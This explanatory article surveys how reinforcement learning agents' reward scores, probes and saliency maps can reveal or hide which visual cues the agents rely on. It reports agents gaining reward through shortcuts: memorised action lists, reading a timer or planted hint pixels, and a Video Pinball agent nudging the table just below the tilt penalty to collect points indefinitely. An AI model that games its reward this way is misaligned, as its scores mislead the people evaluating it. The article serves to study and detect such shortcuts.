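# Whether reward scores show what reinforcement learning agents have learned about visual cues

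## Reward, scores and three meanings of "learning a cue"

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot arm, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Many agents act on images alone, with no labels to show where the ball is or which button is lit. Designers usually intend such an agent to use a particular visual cue, which is a part or property of the image, such as an object's position, colour or motion, that carries information about the right action. A high score doesn't show that the agent uses this cue, because it can earn the reward in some other way and ignore the cue entirely. An agent with a lower score can even depend on the cue more than one with a higher score.

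### From pixels to a score

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual vocabulary. At each time step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a reward. An agent that cannot see the whole state receives partial information about it, called an observation. For example, in the platform game that Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues built for *KAGE-Bench* (2026), the agent has to run and jump to the right. Its observation at each step is one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels.

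The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and π(a|o) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees observation o. A neural network computes the policy. The network's weights start out random, and its actions are at first not much better than random. Training changes the weights in small steps to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

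The quantity that training pushes up is the return: the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The expected return of a policy is

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E stands for the average over everything random (the starting state, the environment's responses, the policy's own choices). With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its face value. Nothing in the formula refers to the image. Pixels enter J only through the actions that the policy takes on seeing them, and most of the trouble in this subject starts there.

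Researchers report a training score, which is the average return or success rate in the environment where the agent trained, and a test score, which is the same average in environments that they changed or held back from training. The two scores can differ widely. When Cherepanov and colleagues changed the background of their game but not its physics or rewards, a standard agent's average success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.42. Return and success rate can also differ. In a game that deducts reward for every jump, a fixed policy of "right and jump" that ignores the picture completes the course in 59% of episodes, but its return is about −5,000, far below that of the trained agents.

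A raw score also means little unless we know what random play and the best possible play would score. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) computes both for a set of small control tasks. In one task, random play earns 67% of the best possible score, so an agent that also earns 67% need not have learned anything.

Each training run starts from a random number called the seed. In the maze experiments of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), the seed fixes both the network's initial weights and the levels on which the agent trains. With a new seed, the same code produces a different agent, sometimes with the same score but different behaviour. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs with the same accuracy-based reward, in which a measure of behavioural dependence came out at +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, the sign changing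 by chance alone. A finding about what one trained agent depends on may therefore not hold for the training method in general.

### Readable, salient, relied on

Learning a cue can mean that information about it is *readable* from the agent's network. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts a cue such as the ball's position from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information.

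The claim may instead be that the cue is *salient*. A saliency map scores each input feature by its estimated influence on the network's output, and a cue is salient if much of the total score falls on it. Researchers often call an object's share of the saliency the agent's "attention" to the object.

The claim that an agent has learned a cue may instead be about behaviour. An agent's *reliance* on a cue is how much its actions change when only that cue changes, for example when the ball is moved and all else is held fixed.

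None of these implies the others. For example, a network can contain readable information that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence-processing networks on an inference task in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. Probes still recovered tense from those networks with roughly 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Much of that information came from ready-made word vectors rather than from the task.

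With images, probes can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, ran probes on a network with random weights. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, probes for features such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.51, compared with 0.17 for always guessing the most common value. Much of the information in an image passes through any network, trained or not. Even in a trained network, activations can hold leftover information that no later step of the computation uses, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

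A saliency map can highlight a cue that the agent does not rely on, because of how the map is produced. Saliency methods have some reputation for responding to edges, so a button with a crisp outline may light up whatever the network has learned. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) mentions this "edge detector effect". Its whole analysis rests on saliency, but it states that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses the highlighted features.

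An agent can rely on a cue that a saliency map or a probe does not detect. Suppose a network presses the left button with near certainty whenever the left lamp is bright. Dimming the lamp a little changes nothing, so a saliency method based on very small changes to the input gives the lamp a value near zero. But switching the lamp off and lighting the other one changes the action completely.

If behaviour depends on a cue, the information must be somewhere in the network, but a particular probe can still fail to find it. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts how simple linear probes could read much more of the board once researchers labelled each square as "mine or theirs" instead of "black or white". Allchin notes that the network's predictions causally depend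 on that encoded board, so a researcher who had tried only "black or white" would have underestimated a cue the network was using. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) describes a similar result in learned simulators of Atari games. At some layers, a linear probe for the ball's position in Breakout does worse than guessing the average, even though those layers encode the position in a nonlinear form.

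### Why equal returns can hide different policies

Take two policies that choose their actions with the same probabilities in every state that training ever reaches. They may differ as much as you like elsewhere. Both start from the same distribution of starting states. Both act alike there, and the environment responds to equal actions in equal ways, so the second state has the same distribution too, and so on to the end of the episode. Written out, the probability of an episode is a product,

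P(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

where ρ is the distribution of starting states, and every factor is the same for both policies. Their returns are therefore equal, exactly, and no number of extra training episodes will pull them apart.

The product above uses π(a|s), the probability of an action given a state, but an image agent chooses its actions from pictures. Cherepanov and colleagues address this difference for agents that act on the current image only. They combine the renderer (the part of the game that draws a picture of each state) and the policy into an "induced" policy over states, and prove that the image agent's return equals the induced policy's return in the underlying task. So two networks that use entirely different pixels get the same return if they act the same way. The proof covers any quantity computed from states and actions, including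 distance travelled and task success. Computing more of these metrics from the same training episodes therefore doesn't help distinguish the two networks if their actions in those episodes are the same.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the general situation "underspecification". A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Scores on a fresh test set of the same kind as the training data therefore won't distinguish these models.

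They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong feature. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that look cancerous, so the marks help a classifier predict cancer, and a model that didn't use them would score worse in training. Every well-trained model should then show the same defect. With underspecification, a model that uses the right features would score just as well as one that uses the wrong ones, so something incidental, such as the seed, determines which one training produces.

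Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that maze agents that differed only in their random seeds navigated about equally well. But when the researchers replaced the familiar goal with two objects that each resembled it in one respect, some agents went for one object and some for the other. The same concern applies to models that answer questions about pictures. According to *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), reward can strengthen strategies that don't use the image whenever those strategies are enough.

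The argument above does not settle how often this happens. Allchin trained agents to steer small hidden machines whose true state he knew at every step. On 86 of 103 machines of a difficult type, his probe failed to find the state in the agent's network. Most of these agents also scored badly, and high rewards were rare among them. For those tasks, a poor score was a fair warning that the agent had missed something. However, the tasks were small, and the agents had to learn a running count or similar memory rather than a visual cue. The probe also tested whether the state could be read from the network, not whether the agent relied on it.

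### Two buttons

In a hypothetical example, an agent faces two buttons, one of them lit. It presses one and the episode ends, with a reward of 1 for the lit button and 0 for the other. In training, the lit button is always on the left, so light and side are redundant cues, meaning that they carry the same information throughout training.

If the light is always on the left during training, the policies "go left" and "go to the light" both earn a perfect score. If the light then appears on either side at random, "go left" drops to 0.5 and "go to the light" stays at 1.0. Going left is a shortcut, a rule that earns reward in training through a cue that stops working when conditions change. Going to the light is a grounded policy because it relies on the cue that determines the right action.

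Add a third agent, which trained with random sides from the start and reached only 0.8.

| Policy | Light in training | Training score | Score with random sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go left" | always left | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "Go to the light" | always left | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Imperfect agent | random side | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The imperfect agent has the lowest training score, but on the random test it scores 0.8, while "go left" scores 0.5. The training scores of 0.8 and 1.0 come from different tasks, and in one of them the answer never changes, so we can't learn much about skill by comparing them.

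Let p be the probability that an agent presses the lit button when the light is on the left, and q the probability that it does so when the light is on the right. If the light is always on the left during training, the training score is p. Training therefore underspecifies the agent's behavior, because q can take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the score.

With random sides, the score is (p + q)/2. Reliance on the light is how much more likely the agent is to press left when the light is on the left than when it is on the right. This equals p − (1 − q), or p + q − 1, which is twice the random-side score minus 1. Reliance is 0 for "go left", 1 for "go to the light" and 0.6 for the imperfect agent, however its errors divide between the two sides.

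So one well-chosen score measures reliance exactly in a world this small, but not in richer tasks, where an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the cue, such as an arm that is too slow. A low training score doesn't count in an agent's favour either. An agent that trained on random sides and learned nothing presses buttons at random and scores 0.5 without relying on the light at all.

Beylier and colleagues ran a real experiment much like this one, in which a simulated, muscle-driven arm had to press whichever of four coloured buttons a display indicated. Agents that trained with the buttons in fixed places scored 76.4. Agents whose buttons shifted at random by 10 centimetres scored −4.5, but a larger share of their saliency fell on the buttons. Whether they also *relied* on the buttons more is a separate question, and researchers disagree about what kind of evidence could answer it.

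One view is that reward scores are enough to show which cue an agent has learned if the tests separate the intended cue from whatever accompanied it in training. Another is that attention profiles, which add up the saliency on each object, reveal differences that don't appear in the scores. A stricter view is that only an intervention, a deliberate change to one input feature or internal activation, can show which cue an agent uses.

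## The view that scores suffice if the tests are well chosen

The case for judging agents by their scores alone starts from the premise that relying on a cue is a fact about behaviour. A difference between two agents' activations or saliency maps has practical consequences only if the agents would act differently in some situation that could arise, and a tester can put them both in that situation and compare their rewards. On this view, when an agent that ignores the intended cue gets a high score, the test is at fault and should be improved.

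In the two-button example, putting the light on a random side was enough to distinguish an agent that had learned "go left" from one that had learned "go to the light", and the tester didn't have to look inside either network. Testers who use scores also don't have to label the objects in the image, and they can compare agents built in different ways.

The argument doesn't cover cases where different actions earn the same reward. If an agent takes a different route whenever a wall is red, and both routes earn the same reward, its score won't show that the colour affects its behaviour. A defender of scores can correctly reply that this habit does no harm under the test conditions, but it may do harm under others.

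### Atari games played from memory

Researchers made an early repair of this kind to the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform for testing agents on dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the console had no source of randomness. Each game began in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore score well with an open-loop policy, a fixed list of actions that it plays back regardless of what the screen shows.

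An algorithm called the Brute demonstrates the problem. It stores every history it has experienced as a branch of a tree, where a history is the list of actions so far and the screens that followed them. In a deterministic game, one visit to a branch is enough to learn its exact reward. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best one and replays it, with an occasional random action to search for something better. It uses the screens only to label the branches, so it has no way to tell an enemy from a cloud, and on a history it hasn't met before it has no basis for choosing an action.

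Machado and colleagues ran the Brute on five games for 50 million frames each and compared it with DQN, a neural network that learns to predict from the screen how much return each action will bring. The Brute beat DQN on two of the games. An earlier paper, which used a different protocol, had reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their repair, which they called sticky actions, is a small change to the environment. When the agent chooses action a at step t, the game executes

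Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς,

where Aₜ₋₁ is the action that the game executed at the step before. With ς = 0.25, a memorised list in which the action changes twenty times gets through on schedule in 0.75²⁰ of attempts, or about 0.3%. After the first slip, the rest of the list no longer fits the game. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the slip.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
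|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN's scores shifted by at most 11%. Machado and colleagues concluded that only the Brute's performance dropped substantially. A third method, which also reads the screen but uses a simpler linear formula, lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, so the change can also somewhat lower the scores of agents that use the screen.

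Milder changes to the tests had not stopped agents from scoring well by memorising. Some researchers began each test game with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing, but the rest of the game stayed deterministic, and methods like the Brute still performed well. Machado and colleagues also report an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone in which agents trained with random disturbances scored lower in undisturbed games than agents that were free to memorise. When the test games also had disturbances, the agents trained with them scored higher.

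Sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25 are now common. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the Atari 100K benchmark, a set of 26 games with about two hours of play in each, follows the specifications of Machado and colleagues, including sticky actions.

A good score with sticky actions is evidence that an agent responds to something on the screen, but it doesn't show what the agent responds to. An agent that steers by the score counter can do as well as one that steers by the ball. The layout of the game also stays the same from one episode to the next, so an agent can still learn what to do at each place.

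### Levels that the agent has never seen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) noted in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, citing earlier work, that sticky actions had often failed to stop agents from memorising particular mazes. To test agents on new levels instead, they built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

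They trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each, then tested them on levels they had not seen before. They repeated this five times with two network designs, the small Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the average percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
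|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the smaller network, increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 16,000 lowered the training score by ten points and raised the test score by almost 21. Ranking these agents by training score would put the one with the lowest test score first. An agent trained on 100 levels can do well by learning each one separately, but with 16,000 it does better by learning rules that carry over between levels. A small network, though, applies those rules less reliably than the larger network completes levels it knows.

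The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a set of random mazes where the agent saw only the nearby cells, the gap between training and test performance was 24 points with 1,000 levels and closed only at about 128,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 16 games, collectively called Procgen. The training sets ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels, and agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap. In one variant, the researchers always presented the levels in the same order, roughly as a deterministic Atari game does. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers shuffled the order for the test, almost nothing the agents had learned helped them on other levels.

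Procgen also has a baseline that bears directly on vision. To find out how much reward an agent can earn without seeing anything, the researchers trained a policy on blanked-out images. In CoinRun it earned 5 points out of a possible 10, and in the maze game 4 out of 10 at the harder setting. They then rescaled each game's return R as

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min is approximately what the blind policy earns and R_max is approximately the best score possible. A normalised score near zero means that the agent does no better than one that sees nothing. A raw score of 5 in CoinRun might otherwise look like half of the skill.

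These experiments date from 2018 and 2019, and many of the networks had fewer than a million weights, so we can't infer from their numbers what larger systems need. Researchers kept using the protocol, however. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference that used Procgen to measure generalisation. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that by 2022 it was common practice to train on the first 200 levels of each game and test on the full range.

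### The timer in Sonic the Hedgehog

A drop in score on new levels shows that something the agent learned doesn't carry over, but the drop may have nothing to do with visual cues. The new levels may require jumps that the agent never practised. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) isolated the visual part in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They call it "observational overfitting" when an agent comes to depend on image features that are irrelevant to how the game works.

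Their example was *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which agents trained on 47 levels earned reward for moving to the right. Saliency maps of a trained agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and background textures. All of these correlate with progress. If a level always unfolds in the same way, the timer indicates where the character is and what comes next, and the background slides backwards as the character moves forwards.

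Song and colleagues then trained an agent on the scoreboard alone. It reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which they had stopped training on the full image. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. Neither experiment measured how much the original agent relied on the timer, because neither changed the timer to see whether that agent's actions changed.

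They also gave the problem a general form. Let s be the true state of the game, and θ a number that identifies the level. The agent sees

φ_θ(s) = h( f(s), g_θ(s) ),

where f(s) is the part of the image that means the same in every level, such as the character and its enemies, g_θ(s) is the part that changes its meaning from level to level, such as the background, and h combines the two into one observation. On a single level, both parts can carry complete information about s. In a simple linear control problem, Song and colleagues show that a policy can take a share α of its signal from f and the remaining 1 − α from g, and that every value of α is optimal on that level. The training score doesn't depend on α at all. Over all levels, only α = 1 is optimal. In a one-step version of the problem, they prove that ordinary gradient training never removes the part that comes from g.

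The design of the network also affects the outcome. Song and colleagues showed networks only the g part, so the networks could succeed only by memorising each level. The smallest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, a larger one could memorise 2 but not 5, and the largest couldn't memorise 2. Song and colleagues also trained 16 image-recognition and game-playing networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen reached the maximum training score of 10.0, rounded to the nearest half point, but their test scores ranged from 3.0 to 6.5.

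Later work, such as *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), looked for training methods that stop agents from learning such features. The Sonic case is encouraging for a defender of scores, since the difference did show up in scores on new levels, but only because those levels differed in the relevant respect.

### What good scores under all conditions would prove

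In each of these cases, a better test exposed a weakness. Two mathematical results support the much stronger claim that an agent *must* have learned how its environment works if it does well enough across a wide enough range of tests.

In the first, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility U, which plays the part of reward. They describe the environment as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A local intervention, written σ, changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by shifting an object ten pixels to the right. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with set probabilities. The agent's regret is its shortfall from the best possible policy under the same conditions,

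δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy].

They prove that if the agent's regret is zero under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the full causal diagram, and all the probabilities in it, for every variable that influences U. This holds for almost all tasks of this kind, and the exceptions require finely tuned numbers. If the regret is at most δ, the choices determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. The error in each probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

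The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose that one condition makes "left" better by a, and another makes "right" better by b. If the second condition applies with probability r and the first applies otherwise, the best choice switches from left to right at r = a/(a + b). The switching point therefore gives the ratio of a to b, and enough switching points determine the whole model.

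Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. Their agent receives an instruction such as "reach state A, then state B", with up to n goals in sequence. Suppose that for every such instruction its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, and the estimate satisfies

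|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101, and at most 0.024 when n is 1,001. The method has the agent choose between two goals that it can't achieve together. A competent agent chooses the more likely one, so its action gives information about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that no such result holds for agents that are competent only at goals one step ahead, because the policy of such an agent can be optimal and still reveal nothing about P.

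The assumptions behind the two theorems are as follows.

| | Changed conditions (2024) | Many goals (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Variables with finitely many values, including all common causes | Finitely many states, each reachable from every other; fixed probabilities; at least two actions |
| What the agent sees | Possibly only some of the variables | The whole state |
| Effect of actions | None on the variables that determine utility | Actions change the state |
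| Task | One known utility; the best policy depends on the conditions | All sequences of up to n goals, with n above 1 |
| Required competence | Low regret under every mixture of local interventions | Near-best success on every goal; no randomness in the agent's choices |

A score from one environment falls far short of these requirements. The 2024 theorem requires the agent's choices under a whole family of changed conditions, and one environment provides them for only one. The 2025 theorem requires an agent that can take instructions, but an ordinary game agent has one reward and no input for giving it another goal. Both theorems also require a guarantee for every condition or goal, while a score is an average, so an agent can score 95% even if it fails completely in one condition out of twenty.

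A guarantee for every goal may be unnecessary. Richens and colleagues tested agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Even when the agents failed completely on some goals, the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, provided the agents did well on average at long sequences of goals.

For visual cues, changing the environment is a more demanding test than changing the goal. Richens and colleagues show that success at every goal in a fixed environment doesn't require an agent to have learned which of two variables affects the other when both change at the same moment, but success across changed environments does. So an agent could excel at every task in a world where colour and shape always go together without having learned which of the two matters.

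Restrictions on the two theorems give further reason for caution. The 2024 theorem excludes tasks in which actions affect later states, and so excludes nearly all of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case. The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that sees the true state directly, so it doesn't cover agents that must infer the state from an image. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes up that restriction, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues related theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

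Even where its assumptions hold, the 2025 theorem shows only that someone could work out a model of the environment from the policy. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the agent uses such a model, for example to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term "world model" is so loose that any policy can be seen as containing one.

### Cue changes that nobody thought of

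The main objection to relying on scores is that a test covers only the cue changes its designer thought of. In CoinRun, for example, the same program generates the training and test levels and always puts the coin at the far right. "Run to the right" and "go to the coin" therefore earn the same score on every held-out level, and the 98% that IMPALA-CNN reached with unlimited levels is compatible with both. When other researchers later moved the coin, agents often ran to the end of the level without it. Adding more held-out levels from the same program would never have revealed this.

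Testing a list of cues is manageable. If ten features agree throughout training, a designer can break the agreement one feature at a time with ten tests, although covering every combination would take 1,024. Writing the list is harder, because an image contains many features that no designer regards as cues.

Defenders of scores can reasonably reply that each failure someone discovers becomes a new test, and benchmarks improve as these accumulate. Researchers later moved the coin in CoinRun and modified the standard Atari games, and *KAGE-Bench* continues this work with changed backgrounds. A level generator can also vary backgrounds, textures and positions at random, so nobody has to suspect a particular one. The rival methods have a similar limitation, since a researcher who intervenes on a cue must also decide which cue to change.

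The reply is most convincing for simulated games, where the designer controls every variable and can randomise almost all of them. It is weaker for agents that work from photographs or camera images, because nobody has a complete list of what varies in those images. Even in a game, the designer may not know which variables to test. Song and colleagues used scores to confirm the role of the Sonic scoreboard, but only after a saliency map had pointed them to it.

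## The view that attention profiles show what scores hide

Saliency maps seem to spare testers from guessing which cue to test, because they give a value to every pixel, including those that nobody regards as a cue. Researchers who favour these maps want to keep the score and add a second measurement, repeated throughout training. They believe that two agents with equal scores but different attention have learned different things.

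### Three ways to compute saliency

Saliency methods differ in how they estimate a pixel's influence on the network's output y, such as the raw score for the action "left".

The simplest method uses the gradient. The saliency of pixel p is

S_p = ∂y/∂x_p,

which is the rate at which y changes when the pixel's brightness x_p changes and every other pixel stays the same. If an increase of 0.01 in brightness raises y by 0.03, the pixel's saliency is 3. Gradient maps are often noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times and averages the gradients. There is also a problem of interpretation, as Greydanus, Koul and colleagues noted in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). Changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce a picture that the game could never show, so it's hard to say what a high value means.

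Greydanus and colleagues preferred perturbation. They smudge a small area of the image with a blur and measure how much the agent's action scores change. The saliency of location (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ ( uₐ(I) − uₐ(I′) )²,

where I is the current image, I′ is the same image with a smudge at (i, j), and uₐ is the network's raw score for action a. For example, suppose that the raw scores for "left" and "right" are 3 and 1, and that smudging the ball changes them to 2 and 2. The ball's location then has a saliency of ½(1² + 1²) = 1. Smudging an empty corner might change nothing, which gives 0. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey square would add edges and a colour of its own, and the network might respond to those. To save time they smudged only every fifth pixel in each direction. For an image of 80 by 80 pixels, that means 256 smudges instead of 6,400.

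Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, leaves the image alone and divides the output y itself among the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe the procedure. It starts at the output, with a relevance equal to y, and works backwards one layer at a time. At each layer it splits the relevance R_j of every neuron j among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

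R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / z_j ) R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j (usually its activation times the weight between them) and z_j is the total of all contributions to j. If neuron j has a relevance of 6 and two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to y. This also means that the relevance of a whole object is simply the sum over its pixels.

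For agents that play Atari games, Lapuschkin and colleagues count only positive contributions, except in the first layer, where they use squared weights. A black pixel has the value 0, so it would otherwise receive no relevance, even if its blackness mattered.

The methods measure different things and can give different results. In the earlier lamp example, the gradient is close to zero, but LRP still divides the whole of y among the pixels.

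### Agents that copied the answer from the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps could expose an agent that scored well for the wrong reason. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders). The brightest pixel indicated the action that a strong expert agent would most probably choose, so an agent that read the hint could ignore the game. Control agents saw random values in those pixels and had to use the rest of the screen.

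After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the hinted agents from the others by watching them play. They could tell them apart with saliency maps in all three games, because the hinted agents' maps highlighted the hints.

They then showed 31 students Breakout clips of one hinted and one control agent, first without saliency and then with it, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

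| | Can't tell | Hinted agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18, while 13 still didn't. Every student saw the plain clips first, so part of the change may come from seeing the same games twice. The saliency maps helped more with the narrower question of what the hinted agent mainly used. About two thirds of students answered "the ball" without the maps, and about two thirds answered "the hint pixels" with them.

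This is good evidence that perturbation saliency can find a planted cue. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because Greydanus and colleagues trained these agents to imitate the expert's choices, not to collect reward. The planted cue was also an easy case, since a few isolated pixels in a fixed place gave the entire answer.

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an agent that had learned from reward to play the Atari game Video Pinball at a level beyond human players. LRP assigned almost no relevance to the flippers, which the agent never used. Instead, the agent steered the ball by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. It first sent the ball through a pipe on the right four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to a pipe on the left, where it could collect points indefinitely.

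A log of the agent's button presses would have been enough to discover the nudging, but the heat maps also showed something the log doesn't contain. During the four passes, relevance fell on a row of icons at the bottom of the screen that count the ball's passes. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved to the left pipe. The agent seems to have used the icons as a counter, although confirming this would require altering them.

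Saliency maps have also helped to explain low scores. Greydanus and colleagues had an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and its maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. They checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

Explanations like these are easy to produce but hard to check. For example, a strong Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, and its saliency fell mostly on its own paddle and hardly on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that it had memorised a precise series of moves against a predictable opponent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists this interpretation among claims that no experiment had tested.

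### Saliency and human gaze

Heat maps are hard to interpret partly because we often don't know where an agent *should* be looking. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used expert human players as the reference. Eye trackers recorded where people looked while they played Atari games almost frame by frame, which gave them enough time to look properly. Since agents get into situations that experts avoid, the researchers also trained a separate network to predict where a human would look in any frame.

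They compared these predictions with perturbation saliency from agents trained by PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly), using 100 frames from each of six games. A correlation of 1 would mean the two maps had the same pattern, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.170 for untrained networks and 0.320 at the end of training.

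More than half of the final agreement with human gaze was present before training began, which makes the starting value as important as the final one. An untrained network has learned nothing about the game, so its agreement must come from the picture and the way the network and the method respond to it.

As similarity to human gaze rose from 0.170 to 0.320 over training, its correlation with the game score averaged 0.813. Similarity to a simple map of motion on the screen correlated with the score at only 0.404, and similarity to a map of eye-catching colours, edges and brightness at −0.258. Guo and colleagues suggest that reward gradually makes useful objects more salient and irrelevant ones less so. That is plausible, but any two quantities that improve with training will correlate, even if neither causes the other.

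A close correlation between attention and score only partly helps the case for a second measure, because if attention just rises and falls with the score, we learn little by measuring it. Guo and colleagues' findings from the frames just before an agent lost a life are more useful. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which PPO does badly, the agents' saliency agreed with human gaze less than usual in these frames. In one frame, the agent's saliency map did not highlight an enemy that the human gaze model did. In Ms. Pac-Man, saliency agreed with human gaze more than usual. It was concentrated on Pac-Man and the approaching ghost, where a human would look, but the agent ran into the ghost anyway.

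The score records a lost life in both games. Guo and colleagues interpret the first loss as a failure of perception and the second as a failure of decision, which a designer would want to repair in different ways. They treat these interpretations as hypotheses to test, not as explanations. Human gaze is also an imperfect standard for judging an agent's attention, because people keep things in memory and can attend to objects without looking at them. An agent whose saliency falls on the number of remaining lives may use the same information as a human and differ only in where it gets it.

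### From heat maps to an attention profile

The case for a second measure would be stronger if agents with matching scores had different attention profiles, and if that difference predicted something about their behaviour. Showing this requires turning heat maps into numbers and comparing them across many agents.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier tracked relevance in Breakout during six training runs. They divided the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average over the whole frame, and plotted the result for the ball, the paddle and the tunnel that good players dig through the wall of bricks. Early in training, the network learned mainly to control the ball. The paddle then gained relevance, followed by the corners where the agent had learned to dig.

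Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf developed a similar measure for variants of Pong in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024). Beylier and colleagues revised it in the larger study with the button-pressing arm and called it the hierarchical attention profile, or h-profile.

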